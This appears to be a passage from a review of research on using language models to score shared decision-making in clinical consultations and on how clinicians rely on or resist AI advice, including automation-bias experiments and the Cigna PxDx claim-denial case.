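Selvaraj and colleagues treat 0.77 as the highest correlation that a model could reach, which puts GPT-4o at 83% of the maximum. But they compared the model with the *average* of the two raters, which is more reliable than either rater alone. If the raters' errors are independent, a perfect model would reach

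√(2 × 0.77 / (1 + 0.77)) ≈ 0.93

GPT-4o's 0.64 is 69% of that, just short of the 70% that the researchers had set as the threshold for strong performance.

The models were much better at some items than at others:

| Correlation with the human scores | Between the two raters | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a decision to make | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2. Support in thinking it over | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
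| 3. Information about the options | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 4. Drawing out preferences | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5. Building preferences into the decision | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The models did best on preferences, which is encouraging because a patient who merely endorses a recommendation usually hasn't been asked for any. But they were close to useless at judging whether the surgeon told the patient that there was a decision to make. This is strange, because Pandi Selvaraj and colleagues studied only this item in the same transcripts and found a correlation of 0.60 using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted how often the surgeon offered options, while the newer method averages the quality of the offers and ignores their number. This difference may explain much of the drop.

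### Why these visits were easy to tell apart

The breast surgery visits came from a trial of a conversation aid, and their average score was 54. The median among general practitioners, according to Ubbink and colleagues, was 16. The scores in the trial were also very spread out, with 30% of visits at 25 or below and 35% at 75 or above, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. If scores elsewhere were half as spread out and the model's errors stayed the same size, GPT-4o's correlation would fall to

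(0.64 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.64² + 0.64² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.38

The model also scored visits about 6 points out of 100 higher than the human raters. This has little effect on a comparison between two groups of patients if the error is the same in both. Random errors average out over many visits, but with a correlation of 0.64, a trial would need roughly 1 / 0.64² ≈ 2.4 times as many visits as with human scores, which is affordable at these prices.

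But the error may differ between the groups when only one uses a decision aid. In the earlier study, a surgeon read the question "Will I need chemotherapy?" aloud from the aid and told the patient that she definitely would. GPT-3.5 Turbo counted this as offering options, but the human raters did not. If a model often made this mistake, its ratings would exaggerate the benefit of the aid.

Selvaraj and colleagues also averaged the scores for each surgeon. The correlation with the human averages was 0.88 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.75 for GPT-4o. With only 12 surgeons, the true correlation for GPT-4o could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, so it is too early to rank surgeons by the models' scores.

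### A harder test in children's surgery

Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, got much worse results. They recorded 21 visits in which families of children with a curved spine and other long-term conditions discussed an operation with the surgical team. Trained coders marked where each of 12 behaviours occurred, such as explaining risks or expressing the patient's preferences. The researchers then tried two ways of reproducing these marks for 7,566 short segments of talk.

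In one, they gave the language model Qwen 2.5 32B the list of behaviours and seven consecutive utterances at a time, without any examples. In the other, they trained a small classifier on visits that people had already coded. It converts the same seven utterances into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then estimates the probability of each behaviour.

| | Average kappa over the 12 behaviours |
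|---|---|
| Language model with a prompt | 0.139 |
| Small trained classifier | 0.227 |
| Both combined | 0.242 |
| Two human coders | 0.695 |

The human figure measures how well two coders agreed with each other on 18 of the recordings, while the programs were compared with a merged version in which a segment counted if *either* coder had marked it, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the merging alone can hardly explain a gap this wide. For the patient's preferences and values, the kappa was 0.66 between the coders and 0.10 for the language model.

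These results don't contradict the correlation of 0.64 in breast surgery, because the task was different. A model can mark the wrong lines and still give a visit roughly the right total. Qwen 2.5 32B is also a fairly small model from 2024, and it had no examples to learn from. Modenesi and colleagues conclude only that researchers should always compare a prompted model with a simple trained one.

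### How test answers leak into training

A fair test of a classifier has to keep all information about the test patient out of its training. Modenesi and colleagues therefore left out one child at a time and trained the classifier on the other 18. They also found three ways in which information about the test patient can still leak into the training.

Two children had two recordings each, so leaving out one recording at a time instead of one child would have let the classifier learn from the same family's other visit. This problem did arise when the researchers tried adding coded examples to the language model's prompt, because for 3 of the 21 recordings an example came from the same child's other visit.

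The third leak is harder to notice. Suppose the researchers put a coded passage from Anna's visit into the prompt when the language model scores Ben's visit. This is a fair way to score Ben, because he is a different patient. But if they then train a second program on the model's scores for Ben and test it on Anna, that program has learned from scores that depended on Anna's own answers. This happened for 3 of the 19 children, and the researchers left the affected results out of their main findings. They could not say how much the leaks would have inflated the scores.

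The breast surgery study may have a milder version of this problem. Selvaraj and colleagues divided the transcripts at random, so many of the 12 surgeons probably appear in both the 40 visits used to write the prompt and the 247 used to test it. They used the 40 only to choose between a few prompts, so the effect is probably small. But their result doesn't show how well the method would work for a surgeon with no visits among those 40.

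### Small models and a different method

Wit, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, used five small, freely available models to score Dutch consultations about melanoma. Scores from the best model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores. Two models built for medical use did worse. They made up content and did not follow instructions. The models also had trouble tracking the order of events and who had said what, which is a serious weakness when the score depends on whether the doctor asked or the patient volunteered. Wit and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet replace human raters.

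An earlier abstract from the project, *Measuring the practice and implementation of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, reported a correlation of 0.83 for the same Gemma model. The project had 26 consultations and set aside 11 of them for development. Correlations from so few consultations can easily change this much when researchers revise a prompt or a calculation.

In *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations*, Ponce-Ponte, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2025) based their method on the theory that people who understand each other begin to talk alike, instead of having a model apply OPTION. Using 157 visits from a trial of decision aids for atrial fibrillation, they trained models to recognize which sentence came next in a conversation. They then divided each visit into ten parts, compared how predictable the doctor's and the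 patient's sentences were in each part, and calculated whether the difference shrank over the visit.

Some of these alignment scores were associated with OPTION-12 scores, but there are good reasons to doubt the link. It appeared only with the worse of the two language models, which picked the right next sentence out of ten 23% of the time, compared with 64% for the better model. The researchers made 16 comparisons and accepted three, using a rule that allows about a fifth of accepted findings to be false. None would have passed with a limit of a tenth. Even a reliable alignment score would be hard to interpret, because a patient who echoes a persuasive doctor also begins to talk like the doctor.

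### Newer models and clearer questions

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, so the breast surgery results are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-5 seems to be the newest model in a published OPTION comparison. *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* (Herschbach, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 61 practice conversations in which German-speaking doctors and medical students typed messages to a simulated patient, such as a 62-year-old craftsman with prostate cancer who "just wants the thing out". The ICC between GPT-5 and a human expert was 0.86 for the total OPTION-12 score, about as high as trained raters reach with each other.

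A newer model is only one possible reason for the better result. Typed chats have no interruptions or transcription errors, and GPT-5 read each chat whole instead of in pieces. The participants had also just seen a flowchart of the steps of shared decision-making, so they may have followed them more recognizably than doctors do in a clinic. Running GPT-5 or a later model on the breast surgery transcripts would help separate these explanations. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) tested the more recent Gemini 3 Pro, but on 12 student encounters with actors, and mainly on rating how well the students took a medical history.

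Models also do better when the question is more explicit. Lopez-Garcia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Physician Risk Communication in Prostate Cancer Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o grade how precisely doctors described risks. The prompt included a series of questions, such as whether the doctor gave a number and whether the number compared treatment with no treatment. With examples added, GPT-4o gave the right score for 85% to 92% of passages, depending on the topic, and human annotators agreed with each other about as often. But judging whether a surgeon took a woman's fears into account requires more interpretation than checking whether a passage contains "10% at one year". In psychotherapy, where raters judge things like whether client and counsellor like each other, the review *Artificial Authority* reports a correlation of only about 0.50 between GPT-4's ratings and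 those of experts.

Software could also find the relevant passages and leave people to judge them. *Development and validation of a natural language processing system* describes a program that picks out the 5 to 20 sentences in a prostate cancer consultation most likely to concern each key topic, so that a person can grade those instead of the whole transcript.

### Privacy limits the choice of model

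Consultations contain very private information. Selvaraj and colleagues could use commercial models because staff had removed names and other identifying details in three rounds, which took a lot of work. Modenesi and colleagues and Wit and colleagues kept everything on local computers, which protected privacy but restricted them to smaller models. This may partly explain their weaker results.

Video is even harder to anonymize, though it captures tone and facial expression. Khaikin, Tiruvadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Audiovisual Phenotyping for Measuring Communication, Shared Decision-Making, and Trust*, filmed interviews with 24 people with depression about their care and used software to label the emotions in their faces, voices and words. Only six recordings were usable. Three of the four patients who had rated their care highly showed signs of distress, disappointment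 or confusion while describing good experiences, and the researchers suggest that patients may report more satisfaction than they feel. But the patient with the lowest score for shared decision-making looked amused and joyful while describing a bad experience, so it is doubtful that the software's reading of faces can be used to check what patients report.

### Agreeing with raters who may be wrong

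All these studies evaluate a model by how closely its ratings match those of human raters, so a model that matched them perfectly would also miss the same things they do, such as anything Mr de Vries read at home.

Some of a model's "errors" may be improvements. In one practice chat, GPT-5 gave the doctor credit for exploring the patient's fears, although the patient had brought them up unprompted. Under the OPTION-12 manual, this is a mistake because the item is about what the clinician does. But GPT-5's answer would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether the patient's fears came up at all. In the Dutch project, the models sometimes chose better quotations to support a score than the human coders did.

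In other errors, GPT-5 was clearly too generous. In another chat, the doctor discussed only the effects and side effects of drugs and left out the pros and cons of the other treatments. The human rater scored this as a minimal attempt, while GPT-5 scored it as a good standard. Overall, GPT-5 gave the higher score in 69% of chats and the human rater in 21%. This leniency is a problem for detecting endorsement because the score should identify doctors who explain only the recommended treatment.

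### When doctors are judged by the score

Medical teachers already use automatic feedback on students' practice conversations. *Large Language Model–Powered 3D Avatars to Train Shared Decision-Making* describes a system in which students talk to a simulated patient and get written comments from the model o3-mini, unless the conversation was too short to judge. Selvaraj and colleagues call such feedback for practising clinicians "theoretical" and recommend their method mainly as a research tool.

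Because the scores are cheap, hospitals and insurers will still be tempted to use them to set pay or check compliance, for example with Medicare's rule on lung cancer screening. None of these studies tested the effects of such uses, but there are signs that the scores would be easy to game. Pandi Selvaraj and colleagues compared the language models with a program that flagged every line containing "option", "choice", "decision" or "either". Without examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better overall than this program. Adding examples helped, but the model still missed a surgeon's remark to a patient that "you can decide whatever you want, so that's fine".

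Newer models are surely harder to game than a word list, but a doctor whose pay depends on the score still has a strong reason to learn phrases that raise it without affecting the decision. Human raters can fall for such phrases too, but they rarely score more than a few of a doctor's visits. A doctor who gets a score after every visit can find out within weeks which phrases raise it. Nobody's pay depended on the scores in these studies, and the correlations would probably be lower if it did.

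Updates to the model could also change a doctor's score. When OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the June version, the share of flagged passages that actually offered options fell from 24% to 16%, with the same prompt and the same 14 conversations. A hospital that uses automatic scores would therefore need people to rescore a random sample of visits regularly, and after every model change, to find out whether a change in scores came from the doctors or from the model.

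## What experiments show about people who receive AI advice

A doctor who takes advice from an AI system is in the same position as a patient who takes advice from a doctor. If the software rates a lump as harmless, a radiologist can agree after examining the image or agree without examining it, and the report will look the same either way. Experiments make it easier to tell the two apart because researchers can choose in advance which advice will be wrong.

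### Why agreement reveals so little

*Reliance* is the extent to which a person's final decision follows advice. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Suppose three doctors answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system that answers 180 of them correctly. Dr Adams accepts all the AI's answers. Dr Brown accepts 176 of the right answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Dr Clark rejects 18 answers at random.

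| | Dr Adams | Dr Brown | Dr Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 180 of 180 | 176 of 180 | 164 of 180 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 83% |

Dr Brown and Dr Clark have the same agreement rate, although only Dr Brown used any judgement. Accuracy isn't much better for identifying endorsement, since Dr Adams scores only 5 points lower than Dr Brown without reading the questions. Dr Adams and Dr Brown differ clearly only in the 20 cases with wrong advice, where Dr Adams rejected 0% and Dr Brown rejected 70%.

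A good AI system rarely gives wrong advice. One that is right 99% of the time makes about two errors in 200 cases, so researchers often insert errors themselves. They also need cases where the advice is right, to distinguish doctors who recognize the errors from doctors who distrust computers and reject everything.

### Comparing the first answer with the final one

The agreement rate also includes cases where the doctor would have given the same answer without any advice. To exclude these, researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice, then let people revise it. For numerical answers, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

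weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a doctor estimates the risk of cancer at 20%, the AI system's estimate is 60%, and the doctor then changes their estimate to 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. If the doctor's first estimate already matches the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the case is excluded.

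For answers that are simply one thing or another, the usual measure is the switch rate:

switch rate = decisions changed after seeing the advice / all decisions

If a doctor at first disagrees with the AI system in 50 of 200 cases and then switches to its advice in 40 of them, the switch rate is only 20% of all cases, although the doctor switched in 80% of the disagreements. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

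Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that does:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 10 used the first measure and 9 the second. Plain accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16.

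Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are easy to misread separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI system's answer, and could then change their own. Those who saw only the AI's answer switched to right advice 30% of the time (their relative AI reliance) and to wrong advice 28% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 72%), so they could hardly tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

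Subtracting one switching rate from the other is a simple way to check for this. Someone who switches at random gets a difference of about zero, however often they switch.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

People can lose accuracy by following advice too often or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI system when it disagrees with their own first answer. They then compare the person's score with three others:

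- the *baseline*, which is the better of the AI system's score and the person's score without advice
- the *benchmark*, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of both answers
- the *constrained benchmark*, which is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI system exactly as often as the person did

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

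discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − person's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a doctor's first answers to the same 200 questions differ from the AI system's in 50 cases. The AI system is right in 35 of these and the doctor in 15. They agree in the other 150 cases, and both are right in 145 of those. The baseline is the AI system's score alone, which is 35 + 145 = 180. If the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right, the benchmark is 145 + 50 = 195.

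Suppose that the doctor follows the AI system in 35 of the 50 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but the AI system is wrong in 7 of those 35. The doctor's score is 145 + 28 + 8 = 181. The reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 14/15, or 93%. Another doctor with the same first answers follows the AI system 45 times, including all 35 cases where it is right. This doctor relies on the AI system far too much but scores higher, at 145 + 35 + 5 = 185. The reliance loss is 10/15, or 67%, and the discrimination loss is zero.

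Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The participants followed the advice too often, as the original researchers had concluded, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by using their answers as well as the AI's. Good judgement can't improve results much in an experiment like that, because accepting all the advice is close to the best strategy.

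### Doctors who get flawed advice from language models

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it contradicts one's own knowledge or the available evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

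Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the harm was probably greater among those who read the flawed advice.

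However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may reflect help that the second group did not get, rather than errors that led people away from correct answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did compare wrong advice with no advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved without advice.

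Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw AI advice. The 46 doctors, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the textbook or guideline passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

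These doctors were much better at telling good advice from bad than the people who judged hotel reviews. They switched 64% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right, and gave up their answer 35% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong. The second figure is rather uncertain because it comes from only 48 decisions.

Yet the doctors would have scored higher by copying CORA, which was right about 87% of the time. Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on Llama-4 Scout, the best of the freely available models they tested. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93% of the questions correctly in a larger test. As models improve, a doctor who accepts all AI advice will look better when judged only on accuracy.

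### Doctors who change the advice

Some people neither fully accept nor fully reject AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every possible choice beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see the AI system's recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each doctor got no advice on one randomly chosen case.

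| | Best treatment chosen | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommendations were mostly poor, because the researchers picked the kind of case the AI system handles badly. Doctors who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time. Without advice, they would have chosen it 8.0% of the time, so the advice accounts for about 19 percentage points of the agreement. This shift was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which looks like automation bias.

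But many doctors chose a treatment close to the recommended one, for instance with slightly less fluid. They did this more often when the recommendation was poor (39%) than when it was good (21%). When it was poor, these nearby choices were much more often the best treatment than choices further away. A measure that counts only acceptance and rejection would record nearby choices as rejections and miss the influence of the advice. The weight of advice could capture that influence, at least for the amount of fluid.

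Sivaraman and colleagues think a doubtful recommendation made doctors look at the case again. One doctor wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me". But only seven participants said the advice had made them think harder, and the improvement over no advice (56.3% compared with 47.1%) could be due to chance.

In these trials, doctors read written cases alone, with no patient to talk to and no other patients waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language-model advice have this limitation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were indistinguishable from those of other doctors. This suggests that the doctors were not copying from the chatbot.

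### Wrong suggestions about medical images

The largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

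| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' figures are what one would expect if they had followed about 80% of the suggestions, whether right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists were more selective, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

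Experience also mattered in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at the same brain scans with and without AI. In scans where the software had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable both times. Each experience level had only three readers, so one unusually careful or careless reader could change these figures a good deal.

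Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found the same pattern among 20 radiology residents in Turkey, who read written descriptions of breast images with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77% to 45% among junior residents but stayed at about 90% among senior residents. The junior residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, but often followed the wrong ones anyway. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the senior residents might have missed smaller errors.

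Experience probably protects people because it lets them answer the question without the advice. This is worrying for patients who ask a chatbot about their treatment, because they know less than a junior resident and are less able to check its answer. However, none of these studies tested patients.

AI advice can improve accuracy overall even if wrong advice makes some individual decisions worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI system was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. On those figures, the advice would reduce overall accuracy only if the system were wrong in more than about 58% of cases.

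People also defer to human colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had read first. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI system. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI system as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI system raised more false alarms.

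### Whether explanations help

Explaining AI advice often makes it more persuasive without helping people notice when it rests on a bad reason. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concluded that explanations had rarely led people to rely on AI advice appropriately, and newer results are only a little better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed right advice and wrong advice by about the same amount. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to adopt right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice.

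The type of explanation matters. The table compares how often people switched to right advice with how often they gave up a right answer after wrong advice:

| | Switched to right advice | Gave up a right answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues), no explanation | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 |
| Hotel reviews, important words highlighted | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 |
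| Dermatology (Chanda and colleagues), no citation judged supportive | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26.0 |
| Dermatology, at least one citation judged supportive | 76.9% | 65.2% | 11.7 |

Highlighting the words the AI system based its answer on helped people judge the hotel reviews slightly better. In the dermatology experiment, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought no citation did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer even if it lacks the fact needed to settle the question.

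Doctors judged the citations supportive more often when CORA was right, so the citations were of some use. The comparison also doesn't prove that citations caused the harm. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Researchers would have to vary the citations at random to test whether they caused the harm.

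In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and had each radiologist diagnose 20 cases. One group received no advice. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without advice and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis.

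Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. It probably did compared with the list, since radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 63% to 80% of the time when they saw the list. But those who saw only the diagnosis followed wrong ones about as rarely (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% compared with 75%). The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it was no longer significant in the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong.

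The poor results with the list are surprising, since shared decision-making depends on showing people several options. The sepsis doctors also did no better with a list, and some found it confusing. But these lists ranked possible answers to a question that had one right answer, whereas a decision aid explains what each option would mean for the patient.

Explanations seem most useful when they make the AI system's answer easy to check. Earlier work summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. A doctor can quickly look up a drug dose in a guideline, but a heatmap of which parts of an X-ray influenced the software's answer does not show whether a shadow is pneumonia. This may be why visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice in a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, described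 in *AI Consilium* (2026).

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI system's advice is one of the more promising remedies. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved reliance, along with second opinions, whereas showing how uncertain the AI system was had no effect. Committing first does not always help, however. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some predicted before seeing the AI system's assessment and others saw it immediately, and the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy.

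But making everyone work through the case without help first removes much of the time that AI might save. People may also stick to their own answer, as those who judged hotel reviews did when they rejected most of the correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

But late advice can still be useful. The dermatology doctors gained almost 12 points after committing to an answer, although some of that gain may have come from thinking again. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more collaborative method in a randomized trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI system each assessed the case independently, and the AI system then wrote a synthesis of both assessments. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with this method than with conventional resources,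 whether the AI system gave the first or the second opinion, but not clearly better than the AI system alone.

Answering before seeing the advice may itself reduce over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures require this first answer, so they may overstate how independently people decide when the advice is on the screen from the start, as it often is in practice.

### Warnings and training

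General warnings about an AI system's reliability do little to help people reject wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Such a warning can make people follow advice less often, but it doesn't tell them which advice to reject. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it might reduce reliance loss but doesn't change discrimination loss.

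Training in using AI did not prevent harm in the Pakistani trial, where every doctor had taken the 20-hour course. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The radiology results suggest that training in the medical task itself, which takes years, protects people better.

### Decisions without a right answer

Nearly all these measures require a right answer. Suppose Mr de Vries leans towards having his kidney tumour monitored, an AI system recommends surgery, and he changes his mind. He made good use of the advice if he fears an untreated cancer more than an operation, but if he fears the operation more, he gave up a choice that suited him. A researcher would need to know what he values to put him in the right row of the table, and the advice may have changed what he says he values.

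For preference-sensitive decisions, the remaining measures are the agreement rate, the switch rate and the weight of advice. None of them shows whether a person made the decision or only agreed to the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out a similar gap for generative AI, whose outputs often can't be compared with a single correct version.

A panel of experts can sometimes supply a standard, as in the sepsis experiment. But without advice, the doctors in that experiment chose almost eight different treatments per case on average, and a panel that has never met the patient can't know how much risk they would accept. Guo and colleagues' framework is more flexible, because its scores could in principle reflect how well each option suits the person.

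Preference-sensitive decisions involve some facts that people can get wrong. If an AI system told Mr de Vries that doctors never monitor small kidney tumours, researchers could check whether he noticed the error. But he could notice every false statement and still accept surgery without asking himself which risk he would rather live with.

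## What records of AI use show

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a hospital or an insurer usually doesn't know which advice was wrong. It has only records from everyday work, such as how long each decision took, how often people overrode the software, and what they typed to a chatbot.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known record of this kind concerns PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims, though it was not AI in the modern sense. The news organization ProPublica reported on it in March 2023. The system used a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, the software flagged it, and a doctor employed by Cigna signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending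 an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described clearing 50 at a time in ten seconds.

One denied claim was for a $350 blood test that had revealed a man's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no documented deficiency before the test. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a patient's file that fast, so if the figure is right, the doctors merely endorsed nearly all of these denials. They may still have reviewed a few, since a doctor who studied one claim in a hundred for two minutes and clicked through the rest would also average 1.2 seconds.

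Cigna disputes the figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their case, Cigna argues that its doctors could work quickly because its coverage policies already state when each test is necessary. This argument has some merit, since a doctor has little to judge when a rule already decides the answer. But the patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 say it had promised them that a doctor would make that judgement.

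In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits, but let some patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected Cigna's reading of its health plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

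Successful appeals are another sign of careless decisions. A later ProPublica article, on a congressional inquiry, reports that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. So about 16% of the refusals were overturned. PxDx denials are a separate group, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal them. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, 95% of the denials would stand, whether or not they were right.

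### Clinicians who override the software

The override rate is the share of recommendations or warnings that people reject. For medication alerts, mostly from older programs with fixed rules, it ranged from 46% to 96% in a review cited by *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). Rates this high mean that doctors aren't automatically accepting every alert, but they aren't evidence of judgement, because doctors could be dismissing alerts without reading them.

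*Learning from Disagreement* argues that overrides are valuable data for training AI because they show which of two actions a clinician prefers for a patient. That is true if the clinician considered the recommendation, but a click doesn't record whether they did. When clinicians override 96% of alerts, many of the clicks are probably reflexes.

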